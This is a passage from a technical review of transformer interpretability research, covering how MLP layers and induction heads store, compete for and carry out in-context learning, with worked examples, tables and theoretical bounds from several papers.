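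| Part of the matrix | Logit of token 1 | Logit of token 2 | Logit of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both inputs | −1.4 | −1.4 | 2.8 |
| Specific to token 1 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.6 | −6.4 | 2.8 |

The total gives token 1 a probability of about 0.7 and the noise about 0.3. The specific part alone gives token 1 a probability of 0.99.

A singular value decomposition separates the two parts by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In the example, the shared part has a singular value of 4.8 and the specific part 10, so keeping only the stronger piece removes the noise. Theorem 3 proves this for two outputs and α between 0.2 and 0.4. As training continues, the full matrix predicts the noise with probability α, while for its rank-one version this probability shrinks towards zero.

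Chen and colleagues expect the result to extend to larger vocabularies. The noise would still occupy a single direction, but not necessarily the weakest one. Repeating the calculation with four possible outputs and long training makes the shared part the strongest piece, so discarding the weakest pieces would leave the noise in place. This may help explain why truncation only slightly improved their two-layer model without MLP layers, whereas removing an MLP layer almost eliminated the noise.

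### "The" comes before the name in Pythia

Chen and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in the Pythia models, which have MLP layers and public checkpoints from throughout training. They gave the 1-billion-parameter model 100 sentences like the Mary and John example. From about step 10 to step 1,000, it consistently predicted "the" and didn't distinguish between the two names. The correct name began to rise in the model's predictions after about 500 steps and overtook both "the" and the other name after about 2,000.

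Pythia trains on roughly 2 million tokens per step, so "the" appears after about 20 million tokens and the name after about 4 billion. The second figure is within the range Olsson and colleagues gave for the phase change. But this order alone doesn't show that MLP layers store the global statistics, since attention-only models also learn common word pairs before induction.

Editing the weights gives more direct evidence. LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps only the strongest rank-one components of a weight matrix. Chen and colleagues applied it to the input matrix of one MLP layer and kept 0.8% of the full rank, or about 16 dimensions. At step 14,000, this made the correct name 12.3 times as likely as "the", up from 2.3 times.

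A factual prompt gave a similar result. After "Madrid is located in", truncating the last MLP layer lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. The full model still named the right country, since it continued with "the north of Spain". It also predicted "Spain" when the prompt ended in "the country of".

These results fit the idea that late MLP layers promote generic words, but they are weak evidence about where a model stores most of its bigram statistics. Chen and colleagues searched for the layer, matrix and rank that worked best for each task, and such a search can find one helpful edit even if other components also promote "the".

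They also tried LASER on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

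Only Phi-3 with one example gained much. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the Llama gains amount to between 9 and 18 problems. All three models did worse with four or eight examples, possibly because several examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so the truncation mainly removes knowledge it needs.

### Storage in attention and MLP layers

Global bigrams are only a small part of what a model stores. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compared the roles of attention and MLP layers more broadly by training transformers with some weights frozen at their random starting values. One version froze the MLP layers, and another froze the query and key matrices. A third, called MixiT, replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that does not depend on the input.

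In the retrieval task, the model received up to 30 key-value pairs and had to return the value of one key. For memorisation, it had to learn 262,144 random pairs during training. Each value was one of 512 options, so it takes 9 bits to store.

| Model | Retrieval from context | Memorised pairs | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| MLP layers frozen | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
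| Queries and keys frozen | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

The model with frozen MLP layers could still do induction perfectly but memorised little, while MixiT memorised well but did poorly at induction. These results strongly support the view that induction depends mainly on attention and memorisation mainly on MLP layers. They also show that the induction circuit doesn't need trained MLP layers.

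Freezing the MLP layers also halves the number of trainable parameters. If each remaining trainable parameter had stored as much as before, the model would have memorised about half of the pairs, so having fewer trainable parameters explains only part of the fall to 19%. Freezing the queries and keys removes 8% of the trainable parameters, yet the model failed to memorise 31% of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP layers work together to store information.

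It is more surprising that the model with frozen queries and keys succeeded at retrieval. Its query and key matrices couldn't change during training, but their inputs could, because the embeddings, value matrices and MLP layers were still trained. Induction heads still formed, and the model came close to the fully trained one on educational web text, with a loss of 3.16 nats against 3.05. Dong and colleagues left the model with frozen MLP layers out of that comparison, so their experiment doesn't measure how much natural-text prediction depends on training those layers.

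Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, located stored memories by swapping weights between checkpoints. They trained a one-layer transformer on random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced the whole training set with new sequences halfway through. By the end of training, the model had forgotten the original set. When they combined its final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch, the hybrid recalled the original sequences above chance without further training.

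The old MLP weights must therefore hold information about the old sequences in a form that the new attention weights can still use. A linear classifier could also identify new sequences from the attention output with over 80% accuracy early in training, and its accuracy kept improving. The same classifier never reached 50% on the MLP output. Nguyen and colleagues infer that attention learns a reusable way to summarise a sequence, and the MLP layers store what comes next in it.

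The attention weights could also store some of the bits, since a hybrid with new attention weights and old MLP weights can recall bits at above-chance rates and still miss many. Combining old attention weights with new MLP weights would check this. Random bits have no common pairs or grammar, so the experiment tests verbatim memory rather than the statistics of language.

Attention can store associations. Dana and colleagues proved that a single attention layer without an MLP layer can memorise the next token for at least Hd_h + d different sequences of any length, where H is the number of heads, d_h is the dimension of each head, and d is the width of the residual stream. With 20 heads of dimension 10 and a residual stream of width 10, the layer can memorise the next token for at least 210 sequences.

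They also trained such models to memorise a random next token for each of the 2,500 possible pairs from a vocabulary of 50. The models stored more associations than guaranteed, and the number grew in proportion to the number of heads. The correct next token depends on both tokens in the pair, so a bigram table can't supply it and the associations must involve the heads.

If a head in an attention-only model holds global associations as well as moving information from the context, ablating it damages both functions. This may be why ablating most non-induction heads improved the in-context learning scores of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models.

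## How MLP layers support a rival to the induction head

Global bigram statistics are the same in every context, but a model can also store separate statistics for each source in its training data and use the context to choose between them. Its predictions then improve as the text gets longer and the source becomes clearer, which is a form of in-context learning that doesn't need an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found that their two-layer transformer could learn to do this with its MLP layers. Whether it did so or formed an induction head depended largely on how varied the training data were.

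Each training sequence, of up to 256 tokens, came from one of K random Markov chains drawn before training. A model can do well on these sequences by memorising the K chains. The tests also included new chains, where memorising doesn't help but an induction head does.

### Recognising a source or counting pairs

Suppose a model has memorised two chains that use only the tokens A and B. In the switching chain, the next token differs from the current one 90% of the time. In the repeating chain, it is the same 90% of the time. The context so far is A B A. The switching chain produces two switches in a row with probability 0.81, and the repeating chain with probability 0.01. If the two chains were equally likely to begin with, the text comes from the switching chain with probability 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.99. The next token is therefore B with probability

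0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89.

A model that counts pairs can use only one earlier A. If all chains are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one imaginary case for each possible successor, which gives B a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

Recognition is faster because every pair in the context is evidence about the whole chain, so the step from B to A also helps to predict what follows A. But if the text comes from an unfamiliar chain that switches half the time, then as the text gets longer, the pair counter approaches the correct probability of 0.5, while the recogniser usually settles on one of its two chains and predicts 0.9 or 0.1.

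The difference in speed is large for the ten-token chains too. With 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues found that ideal recognition from pairs is close to its best after about 100 tokens, while ideal pair counting needs about 10,000 tokens to match it.

A model can also count or recognise using single tokens alone. Single-token frequencies don't help in the example, because both chains produce A and B equally often, but randomly drawn chains usually differ in how often each token appears. This makes four strategies in total, which Park, Lubana and colleagues had already mapped in a similar transformer in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024).

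Park and colleagues told the strategies apart with two tests. If shuffling the context makes the predictions worse, the model is using pairs. If its predictions on a new chain are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, it is relying on what it memorised. They also found that a weighted mixture of the four ideal strategies fitted each model's predictions almost perfectly.

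Gibson and colleagues reproduced all four phases. With many chains, their models made the jump described earlier, from counting single tokens to counting pairs. With few chains, they moved from counting single tokens to recognising the chain, first from single tokens and then gradually from pairs.

### A circuit for each strategy

To find out how it carries out each strategy, Gibson and colleagues described the transformer as a graph with 23 connections between components. They averaged out one connection at a time, as described earlier, and kept those that affected the predictions most. To check that these were enough, they cut all the discarded connections at once, then tried adding and removing individual ones.

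| Strategy | First attention layer | First MLP layer | Second attention layer | Second MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count single tokens | Averages the context | Turns the average into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Recognise the chain from single tokens | Averages the context | Combines the average with the current token | Minor role | Helps to recall the chain's rule for the current token |
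| Count pairs (induction) | Attends to the previous token | Encodes each pair | Attends to what followed earlier copies of the current token | Turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| Recognise the chain from pairs | Attends to the previous token | Encodes each pair | Averages the whole context | Recalls the chain's rule for the current token |

The circuit that counts pairs and the circuit that recognises chains from pairs have the same first half, which includes a previous-token head. In the second attention layer, the counting circuit picks out matching positions, while the recognition circuit averages over all positions. A previous-token head is therefore weak evidence of induction in a model with MLP layers, because it could be part of a recognition circuit.

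Gibson and colleagues suggest clean-up as a reason why the induction head read mainly from the first MLP layer, although it didn't need to. Another possible reason is that the pair codes were already useful for recognition. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a model trained on 1,024 chains, which, by their estimates, was still few enough for the model to start memorising later.

The circuit for recognising chains from pairs is clearest in the traced model, which had 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the same connections no longer reproduced the model's predictions well, and restoring the performance took many more connections. The general plan seems to hold at those sizes, but the circuit is messier than the table suggests.

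### How the memorising circuit works

Write s_i for the token at position i. The circuit that recognises a chain from pairs has four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous token's identity to each position.
2. The first MLP layer turns each pair of neighbours into a code, λ(s_(i−1), s_i).
3. The second attention layer averages the codes over the context, φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_(i−1), s_i).
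4. The second MLP layer combines this average with the current token to give the next-token probabilities, ψ(s_n, φ_n).

The average φ_n is a task vector, and here the "task" is predicting text from one particular chain. (Large language models also contain task vectors, some of which come from attention heads known as function-vector heads.)

The first MLP layer is necessary because the pair code has to be nonlinear. Compare the sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB, which have seven pairs each:

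| Sequence | A then A | A then B | B then A | B then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AABBAABB | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pairs are quite different, but in both sequences the first token of a pair is A four times and B three times, and the second is A three times and B four times. A linear code is a sum of one vector for the first token and another for the second. Write u_A and u_B for the first-token vectors, and v_A and v_B for the second-token vectors. In both sequences the average code is

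(4u_A + 3u_B + 3v_A + 4v_B)/7.

No later layer can use this average to tell the sequences apart. An added neuron can compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the first token of a pair is A, b is 1 if the second token is A, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 for "A then A" and 0 for every other pair, so its average is 0 in ABABABAB and 2/7 in AABBAABB.

An attention-only model can still use information about pairs because the softmax in its attention layers is nonlinear. An induction head does this by attending only to matching positions. But if the second attention layer weights all positions equally, it needs an earlier MLP layer to make the pair codes nonlinear. Gibson and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer, which lacks the second attention layer, learned neither pair-based strategy, even with an MLP layer.

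### Swapping task vectors

If the second MLP layer gets the chain's identity only from the task vector, then replacing the vector should change which chain's rules the model uses. Gibson and colleagues tested this on a model trained on 128 chains. They ran the model on a sequence from one chain and saved the output of the second attention layer at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's outputs with the saved ones. The model now applied the first chain's rules to the current token of the second sequence. Swapping in the opposite direction had the corresponding effect.

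The swap is stronger evidence than an ablation because it changes the predictions to a specific alternative instead of just making them worse. It also separates the two inputs to the second MLP layer: the task vector, which supplies the chain, and the current token, which arrives by another route. The same test worked on the circuit that recognises chains from single tokens, where the task vector comes from the first attention layer.

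A task vector could hold either the chain's identity or a summary of the pair frequencies in the context. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each of these from the model's task vectors, and compared the results with those from vectors they had optimised for one or the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the model's width, the identity was easier to read from the model's vectors than from vectors optimised for pair frequencies. Pair frequencies were never easier to read from the model's vectors than from vectors optimised for identity. The model therefore seems to store an estimate of which chain generated the context, like the probability of 0.99 in the example.

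During training, the estimated information in the task vectors also rose towards its limit of log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify one of K chains (5 bits for 32 chains).

Park and colleagues looked for the memorised chains in the second MLP layer, which had 256 neurons. They calculated the next-token probabilities that each neuron's output would produce on its own. For a given token, they then found the neuron whose probabilities best matched the memorised successor probabilities. The table shows the average mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

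| Number of training chains | Mismatch for training chains | Mismatch for new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With 4 chains, there are only 40 sets of successor probabilities to store, so a neuron can specialise in one. With 64 chains there are 640, more than the number of neurons, and Park and colleagues found that the model spread each set over several neurons. The small gap at 64 chains therefore doesn't mean the model had memorised little.

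### When the induction head forms first

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, an induction head formed at some point in training if there were more than about 94 chains. This lower threshold is sharp. When they trained 64 models with 94 chains and different random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and the others didn't form one within 50,000 training steps. Near the threshold, two models with the same architecture and data can develop different kinds of in-context learning.

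Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. (Gibson and colleagues' theory of formation time assumes an unlimited supply of chains.) This suggests a race, which they describe by treating the model's prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

p = θ p_ind + (1 − θ) p_mem,

where p_ind and p_mem are the probabilities that the induction and memorising circuits give to the correct token. Training raises θ when p_ind is larger and lowers it when p_mem is larger. The weight also scales how much each circuit learns from the loss, so at θ = 0.9 the memorising circuit's gradient has a factor of only 0.1. A small early lead can then decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually predict better.

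They tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit separately:

- To slow the induction circuit, they reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous token to a tenth of its value. The lower threshold rose about twofold, to nearly 200 chains.
- To speed up memorising, they gave the second MLP layer a learned label for the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold, to nearly 1,000 chains.

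Slowing the induction circuit is the cleaner test, because it leaves the model's architecture and the information available to it unchanged. Supplying the chain's label also makes the task easier, since the model no longer has to infer the chain from the context. So the tenfold shift may come partly from better recognition and not just faster learning. But slowing the induction circuit also moved the threshold, which shouldn't have happened if the threshold depended only on how many chains the model could store.

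### Why the induction head can disappear

An induction head that forms before the memorising circuit may not last. An ideal recogniser has a lower loss on the training chains than an ideal pair counter, so a model can keep improving by memorising. Gibson and colleagues found that in models trained on an intermediate number of chains, an induction head formed first and the memorising circuit later replaced it.

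Park and colleagues gave a model the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which is very unlike the random chains in its training data. While the model still predicted by counting pairs, it continued the sequence with 100% accuracy. After more training, it predicted from the most similar memorised chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one third. In a version with one head per layer, the second layer's attention also stopped picking out matching positions and went back to averaging almost evenly across positions.

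The replacement takes longer as the number of chains, K, grows. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the induction head formed until the model's loss fell below that of an ideal pair counter. This time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so increasing K from 1,000 to 4,000 would make it about four times as long. Above roughly 7,000 chains, the induction head should be permanent.

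This upper threshold is less certain than the lower one because it is an extrapolation. A model whose loss is still falling slowly might start to memorise if it trained for longer. A second estimate uses the share of chains that each model memorised. That share starts to fall above about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the trend continued. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but the second is also an extrapolation.

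### How much the MLP layers matter

Park and colleagues varied the size of the MLP layers. Their usual model had 256 neurons in each MLP layer and needed 64 chains before pair counting appeared. With 16 neurons per layer, 32 chains were enough. With 1,024 neurons per layer, pair counting never appeared with 64 chains. Larger MLP layers therefore favour memorising, as we would expect if they store the chains.

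Making the whole model four times wider had a larger effect, raising the number of chains needed for pair counting from 64 to 1,024. However, Park and colleagues gave all their models the same total computation, so the wider model trained for fewer steps. In their earlier comparison of models trained for the same number of steps, larger models seemed to generalise better. The effect of model size therefore depends on whether the models are compared at equal computation or equal training steps.

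Simpler chains are also easier to memorise. A chain with two tokens has two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a chain with ten. Even 2,048 two-token chains weren't enough for pair counting to take over.

Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model to find out which part of the memorising circuit sets the upper threshold. They supplied neighbouring pairs directly to the first MLP layer, averaged its output, and passed the average and the current token to the second MLP layer. Adding a hidden layer to the first MLP layer made almost no difference, but removing one of the two hidden layers in the second lowered the threshold by about a factor of ten. This suggests that recalling the right rule from thousands of stored ones is much harder than encoding pairs.

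### Task vectors that generalise

Recognition circuits don't always have to memorise. When Gibson and colleagues trained the smaller model on an unlimited supply of chains, it came close to ideal pair counting on new chains, although it couldn't form an induction head. This worked only if the task vector had about 100 dimensions or more. With ten tokens there are 100 possible pairs, so a vector of that size can hold the frequency of every pair, and the second MLP layer can read off the frequencies of pairs that start with the current token.

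The full transformer could do this as well. It still went through all four phases when its second attention layer was forced to average evenly, provided its residual stream was about 100 dimensions wide. Success at predicting new chains therefore doesn't prove that a model with MLP layers has an induction head.

This mechanism can't scale to ordinary text in the same form. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far more than the number of dimensions in any residual stream. An induction head avoids this problem by collecting only the successors of the current token, so it represents at most 50,000 frequencies. A language model could still compress the statistics of the most important pairs, but it would probably struggle to continue a passage of random tokens that way. The repeated-random-token test is useful here because a random passage matches no familiar source and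 contains few of the common pairs that the compressed statistics would keep.

The in-context learning score is less helpful for telling an induction head from a task vector. In the 128-chain case, recognition from pairs needed about 100 tokens to approach its best performance, so it could make the 500th token easier to predict than the 50th, as an induction head does. A good score in a model with MLP layers might therefore come from either mechanism or both.

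### Rivals in labelling tasks

A rival to the induction head can also ignore the context. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network to label an item given eight labelled examples. Each class of item kept the same label throughout training. When the context contained an example of the right class, the network could either copy that example's label or recall it from memory. Reddy calls the network attention-only, but its two attention layers feed a three-layer MLP classifier. With fewer layers, the classifier couldn't memorise the labels perfectly.

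Reddy measured copying by testing the network on new classes with randomly assigned labels, and memory by using contexts that were unlikely to contain the right class. More classes, more variation within each class, and more examples of the right class in the context all favoured copying, which depended on an induction head that formed abruptly. Once copying had brought the loss close to zero, the network stopped memorising because there was little left to learn. Gibson and colleagues describe the same kind of race between copying and memorising.

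If some training contexts lacked the right class, the network always memorised, since copying can't answer those cases. The network avoided this trade-off when some classes were much more common than others. When the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, the network memorised the common classes and copied labels for the rare ones. Word frequencies in natural text follow a similar pattern, so a language model may benefit from learning both strategies.

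In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied models that lose their in-context learning after long training. In these models, the strategy that replaces it combines memorised knowledge with information from the context.

*In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which copying doesn't work. Three sets of rules each assigned their own labels to the same 64 classes of item. The context contained four labelled items that all followed one set, and the network had to label a fifth item that wasn't among them. It therefore had to infer which set applied, as a language model does when it continues "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →".

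The network had two attention layers followed by an MLP classifier, and it learned in three stages:

- It first ignored the context and guessed between the three possible labels, with an accuracy of 30–40%.
- It then attended to the labels in the context but not to the items they belonged to, which raised its accuracy to about 75%.
- Finally, its first layer joined each item to its label and its second layer collected these pairs, and its accuracy reached 100%.

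Labels alone can help by ruling out answers. Suppose there are two sets of rules, no two items share a label within a set, and the fifth item is either "red" or "blue". If another item in the context is labeled "red", the answer must be "blue". With eight items and four examples, the wrong answer appears in the context with probability 4/7, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 79%.

This network solved the task even though it has no MLP layer between its attention layers, so its pair codes are probably close to linear. An average of linear codes still shows which items and labels are present, and two sets of random rules would almost never give the same four labels, in any order, to the same four items. The classifier could therefore identify the rules without knowing which label belonged to which item. The Markov-chain model does need a nonlinear code, because much of the information in the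 chains is in how the tokens pair up.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained versions with several heads per layer. Different heads specialised in different circuits at the same time, and accuracy improved more smoothly, although measurements of the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A larger model's loss curve could therefore look smooth even while one circuit replaces another.

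## When MLP layers can replace attention heads or layers

Gibson and colleagues' transformer could predict new chains even when its second attention layer only averaged the context, because its MLP layers did the remaining computation. Several papers prove how far MLP layers can replace attention in this way. Most prove only that suitable weights exist, and far fewer prove that training finds them.

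### The limit for a single attention layer

No MLP layer can make up for a missing second attention layer unless the model is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using a communication problem. Alice has k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit. Alice may send him one message, but she doesn't know i, so the message must contain at least k bits.

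Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can do induction on the tokens 0, 1 and "?". Alice and Bob could use it as follows:

1. They form the sequence e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, where the f's are Alice's bits. Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0.
2. The only earlier "?" comes just before f_i, so the correct prediction after the final "?" is the bit that Bob wants.
3. For each head, Alice works out the weighted average of the values at her positions, and the logarithm of their total weight. She can do this because the query comes from the final "?", and each key and value depends only on its own token and position.
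4. She sends these numbers to Bob, who combines them with the same quantities for the other positions. This gives him the head's output.
5. Bob runs the rest of the model and reads off the bit.

With h heads, an embedding dimension of m and p bits per number, Alice's message has at most C × hmp bits, where C is a constant. It needs at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

hmp ≥ (n − 1)/(2C).

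A one-layer model must therefore grow in size in proportion to the context length. Two attention layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits per number. Alice's trick fails with two layers because, by the second layer, the keys at her positions already contain information about Bob's tokens.

The bound allows for an MLP layer of any size after the attention layer, since Bob can apply any function in the last step. It also allows for one before the attention layer, because the proof lets each input vector be any function of a token and its position. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved a similar bound for estimating how often each token has followed a longer match, and they explicitly included an MLP layer and layer normalisation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a similar argument applies to recognising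 correctly nested brackets.

These bounds don't explain why Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models failed. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits per number, hmp is about 147,000, well above the context length of 8,192. The theorem leaves open whether a model of that size could carry the whole context to the last position, where a large enough MLP layer could look up the answer. Their one-layer model with an MLP layer never learned to do this.

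*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough for the basic induction circuit, even without MLP layers.

### Matching several tokens with attention alone

MLP layers become more useful when the induction head has to match several tokens, as in A B … A B, where the number of tokens to match, k, is 2. The head should attend to positions where the preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the context.

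Rajaraman and colleagues gave two ways to do this in an attention-only transformer. One uses two layers, with k heads in the first that each copy the token from a different distance back. The other uses more layers with one head each. In the first layer, each position combines its own token with the previous one. In the second, it combines this summary with the one from two positions back, which covers four tokens. Each further layer doubles the window, and a final layer does the matching.

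Rajaraman and colleagues put the depth of the second design at log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, but this appears to be one too few. For k = 1 it gives one layer, which Sanford and colleagues' bound rules out for long contexts. For k = 7 it gives three layers, but Rajaraman and colleagues' own lower bound requires four. Counting the matching layer separately removes both conflicts.

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bounds for attention-only models assume that every layer before the last attends by position alone. Under that assumption, a model with one head per layer can't match four tokens with two layers, or six with three. Yet when they trained standard transformers with one head per layer, two layers learned to match four tokens and three layers learned to match eight, the most they tried. They conclude that the nonlinear parts of the model get around the limit. The trained heads may instead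 have attended partly by content, since the researchers saw some of this when k was larger.

### Saving heads with normalisation and MLP layers

A single head can summarise several tokens by giving them different amounts of attention. Rajaraman and colleagues weight the last k tokens by 1, 3, 9 and so on, from newest to oldest. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, we can write a summary as A's total weight followed by B's, so the pair A B becomes (3, 1). Suppose the context ends in A B. The table compares this pair's summary with the summaries of the four possible earlier pairs.

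| Earlier pair | Summary | Dot product with (3, 1) | Cosine similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| A A | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| B A | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| B B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

Attention scores are dot products, so the head would attend more to the wrong pair, A A, than to the exact match. If the model first rescales every summary to length 1, the dot product becomes the cosine similarity, which is highest for the exact match. Layer normalisation can do this rescaling.

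Rajaraman and colleagues used this to match any number of tokens, k, with three layers and one head in each. The first layer summarises the k tokens ending with the current one, which gives the query. The second summarises the k tokens before the current one, which gives the key. The third compares the query with the keys. The MLP layers only copy each summary to where layer normalisation can rescale it.

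*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, and here the MLP layers do real work. The first head produces only the summary of the k preceding tokens, and the MLP layers calculate the other summary from it:

new summary = current token + 3 × old summary − 3ᵏ × oldest token.

To use this formula, the MLP layers have to find the oldest token. Take the sequence A B A, with k = 2. At the last position, the old summary covers A B and is (3, 1). The oldest token always has a total of at least 3, and any other token has at most 1. Subtracting 2 and applying ReLU leaves (1, 0), which identifies A. The new summary is then

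(1, 0) + 3 × (3, 1) − 9 × (1, 0) = (1, 3),

which is the correct summary of B A.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Work done by the MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, wide | 2 | k, then 1 | None |
| Attention-only, deep | log₂(k + 1) rounded up, plus 1 | 1 | None |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, with normalisation | 3 | 1 | Copying |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, with an extra head | 2 | 2, then 1 | Copying, or none if the model normalises queries and keys |
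| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, main result | 2 | 1 | Calculating the second summary |

Normalisation accounts for most of the reduction in attention heads. With normalised queries and keys, three heads across two attention layers can match any number of tokens without an MLP layer, and adding MLP layers removes only one more head. The detailed proof also uses three MLP layers between the two attention layers, or two if the model normalises queries and keys, whereas an ordinary transformer has one.

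The designs with normalisation also need very precise numbers. Suppose that the last eight tokens are all A, and an earlier stretch differs only in its newest token. The cosine similarity between the two is below 1 by only about one part in 20 million, so the model has to multiply the scores by tens of millions to distinguish the earlier stretch from an exact match. The two-layer designs with normalisation are also unrealistically wide, with 6S + 3 dimensions for a vocabulary of S tokens, or about 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

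Even so, trained models can learn something similar for short matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to match three tokens. The first head's attention increased from the nearest of the three tokens to the furthest and was zero beyond that. The weights in the construction follow the same order, but this result doesn't show that the MLP layers calculated the second summary.

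The accompanying training theorem doesn't show this either. It covers only k = 1, where the second summary is the current token, which the residual stream already supplies. The proof assumes that the MLP layers work perfectly, and training adjusts only the first layer's position scores and then a single number that sharpens the second layer's attention.

### An MLP layer that selects what to match

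In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved a training result for a transformer whose MLP layer has to learn something. The next token in their Markov chains depends on earlier tokens at distances that the model must discover. The model divides the work into three steps:

1. Each head in the first attention layer copies the token from a particular distance back.
2. The MLP layer selects which of the copied tokens to match on.
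3. The second attention layer compares the selected tokens at each position with those at the end of the context, and averages the tokens that followed the matches.

Once the first-layer heads copy cleanly, the score for the token at position j is

s_j = Σ_S p_S × (1 if the tokens at every distance in S match, and 0 otherwise).

Here S is a set of distances, such as {1, 2} for the two previous tokens. The MLP layer learns the weights p_S, which sum to 1. The second attention layer multiplies the scores by a learned number a before applying softmax.

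If the context is F A B C D B E A B and the heads copy tokens from one, two and three positions back, the candidates are the six tokens from C onwards, which each have at least three tokens before them. C follows A B, which are also the last two tokens of the context. E follows D B, so only the B matches. The other four candidates have no match. The table gives the attention when a is 5.

| What the model matches on | Attention on C | Attention on E | Attention on the other four together |
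|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token only | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| The two previous tokens, adding 2.5 for each match | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The two previous tokens, adding 5 only if both match | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An attention-only model can do what the middle row shows, because an induction head's score can add up separate matches. The head's query and key matrices can also select which tokens to match on by ignoring the output of some first-layer heads. The MLP layer adds the ability to make the match all-or-nothing, which requires multiplying the separate matches together. This isn't always an advantage, because if no earlier position matches both tokens, the multiplied scores are all zero and the model just averages the context, whereas the added scores still favour partial matches.

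Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved that training finds this solution in three stages:

- The MLP layer learns first, and the best set of distances comes to dominate exponentially fast.
- Each first-layer head that the chosen set needs then concentrates on its own distance, more slowly.
- Finally, a grows, at a rate that becomes very slow, and the second layer's attention sharpens.

The trained model's output differs from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to L^(−1/8), where L is the context length. A context 256 times longer halves this bound.

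The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Training uses the average gradient over all possible data, and each stage trains one part of the model while the others stay fixed. There must be at least as many heads as distances in the window, the context must be long, and every possible next token must have some minimum probability. The "MLP layer" has one trainable number for each set of distances instead of ordinary neurons. (Chen, Sheen and colleagues report similar convergence in experiments that train all the parts together.)

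The first-layer heads also have to start with preferences for different distances. Chen, Sheen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but with three heads, their formula requires each to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its own distance, even in the most favourable case. The theorem therefore shows that training can find the right selector when the heads already copy almost perfectly. This starting point may also be why the first layer doesn't learn last here, whereas it did in Bietti and colleagues' and Muşat and colleagues' models.

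The selector doesn't always choose the distances that actually determine the next token. Matching on more tokens gives more information, but exact matches become rarer. When all combinations of tokens are equally common, training chooses the set that maximises

log I(S) − |S| log d,

where I(S) measures how much the tokens at those distances reveal about the next one, |S| is the number of distances, and d is the size of the vocabulary. An extra token is worth including only if it multiplies the information by more than d. With three tokens in the vocabulary, it has to triple the information. With 50,000, it would have to increase it 50,000-fold, so this rule would hardly ever favour a longer match in a language model. Natural text is far from uniform, however, and the scrubbing test found induction heads that match several tokens even in a small attention-only language model.

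### Writing an MLP neuron as an attention head

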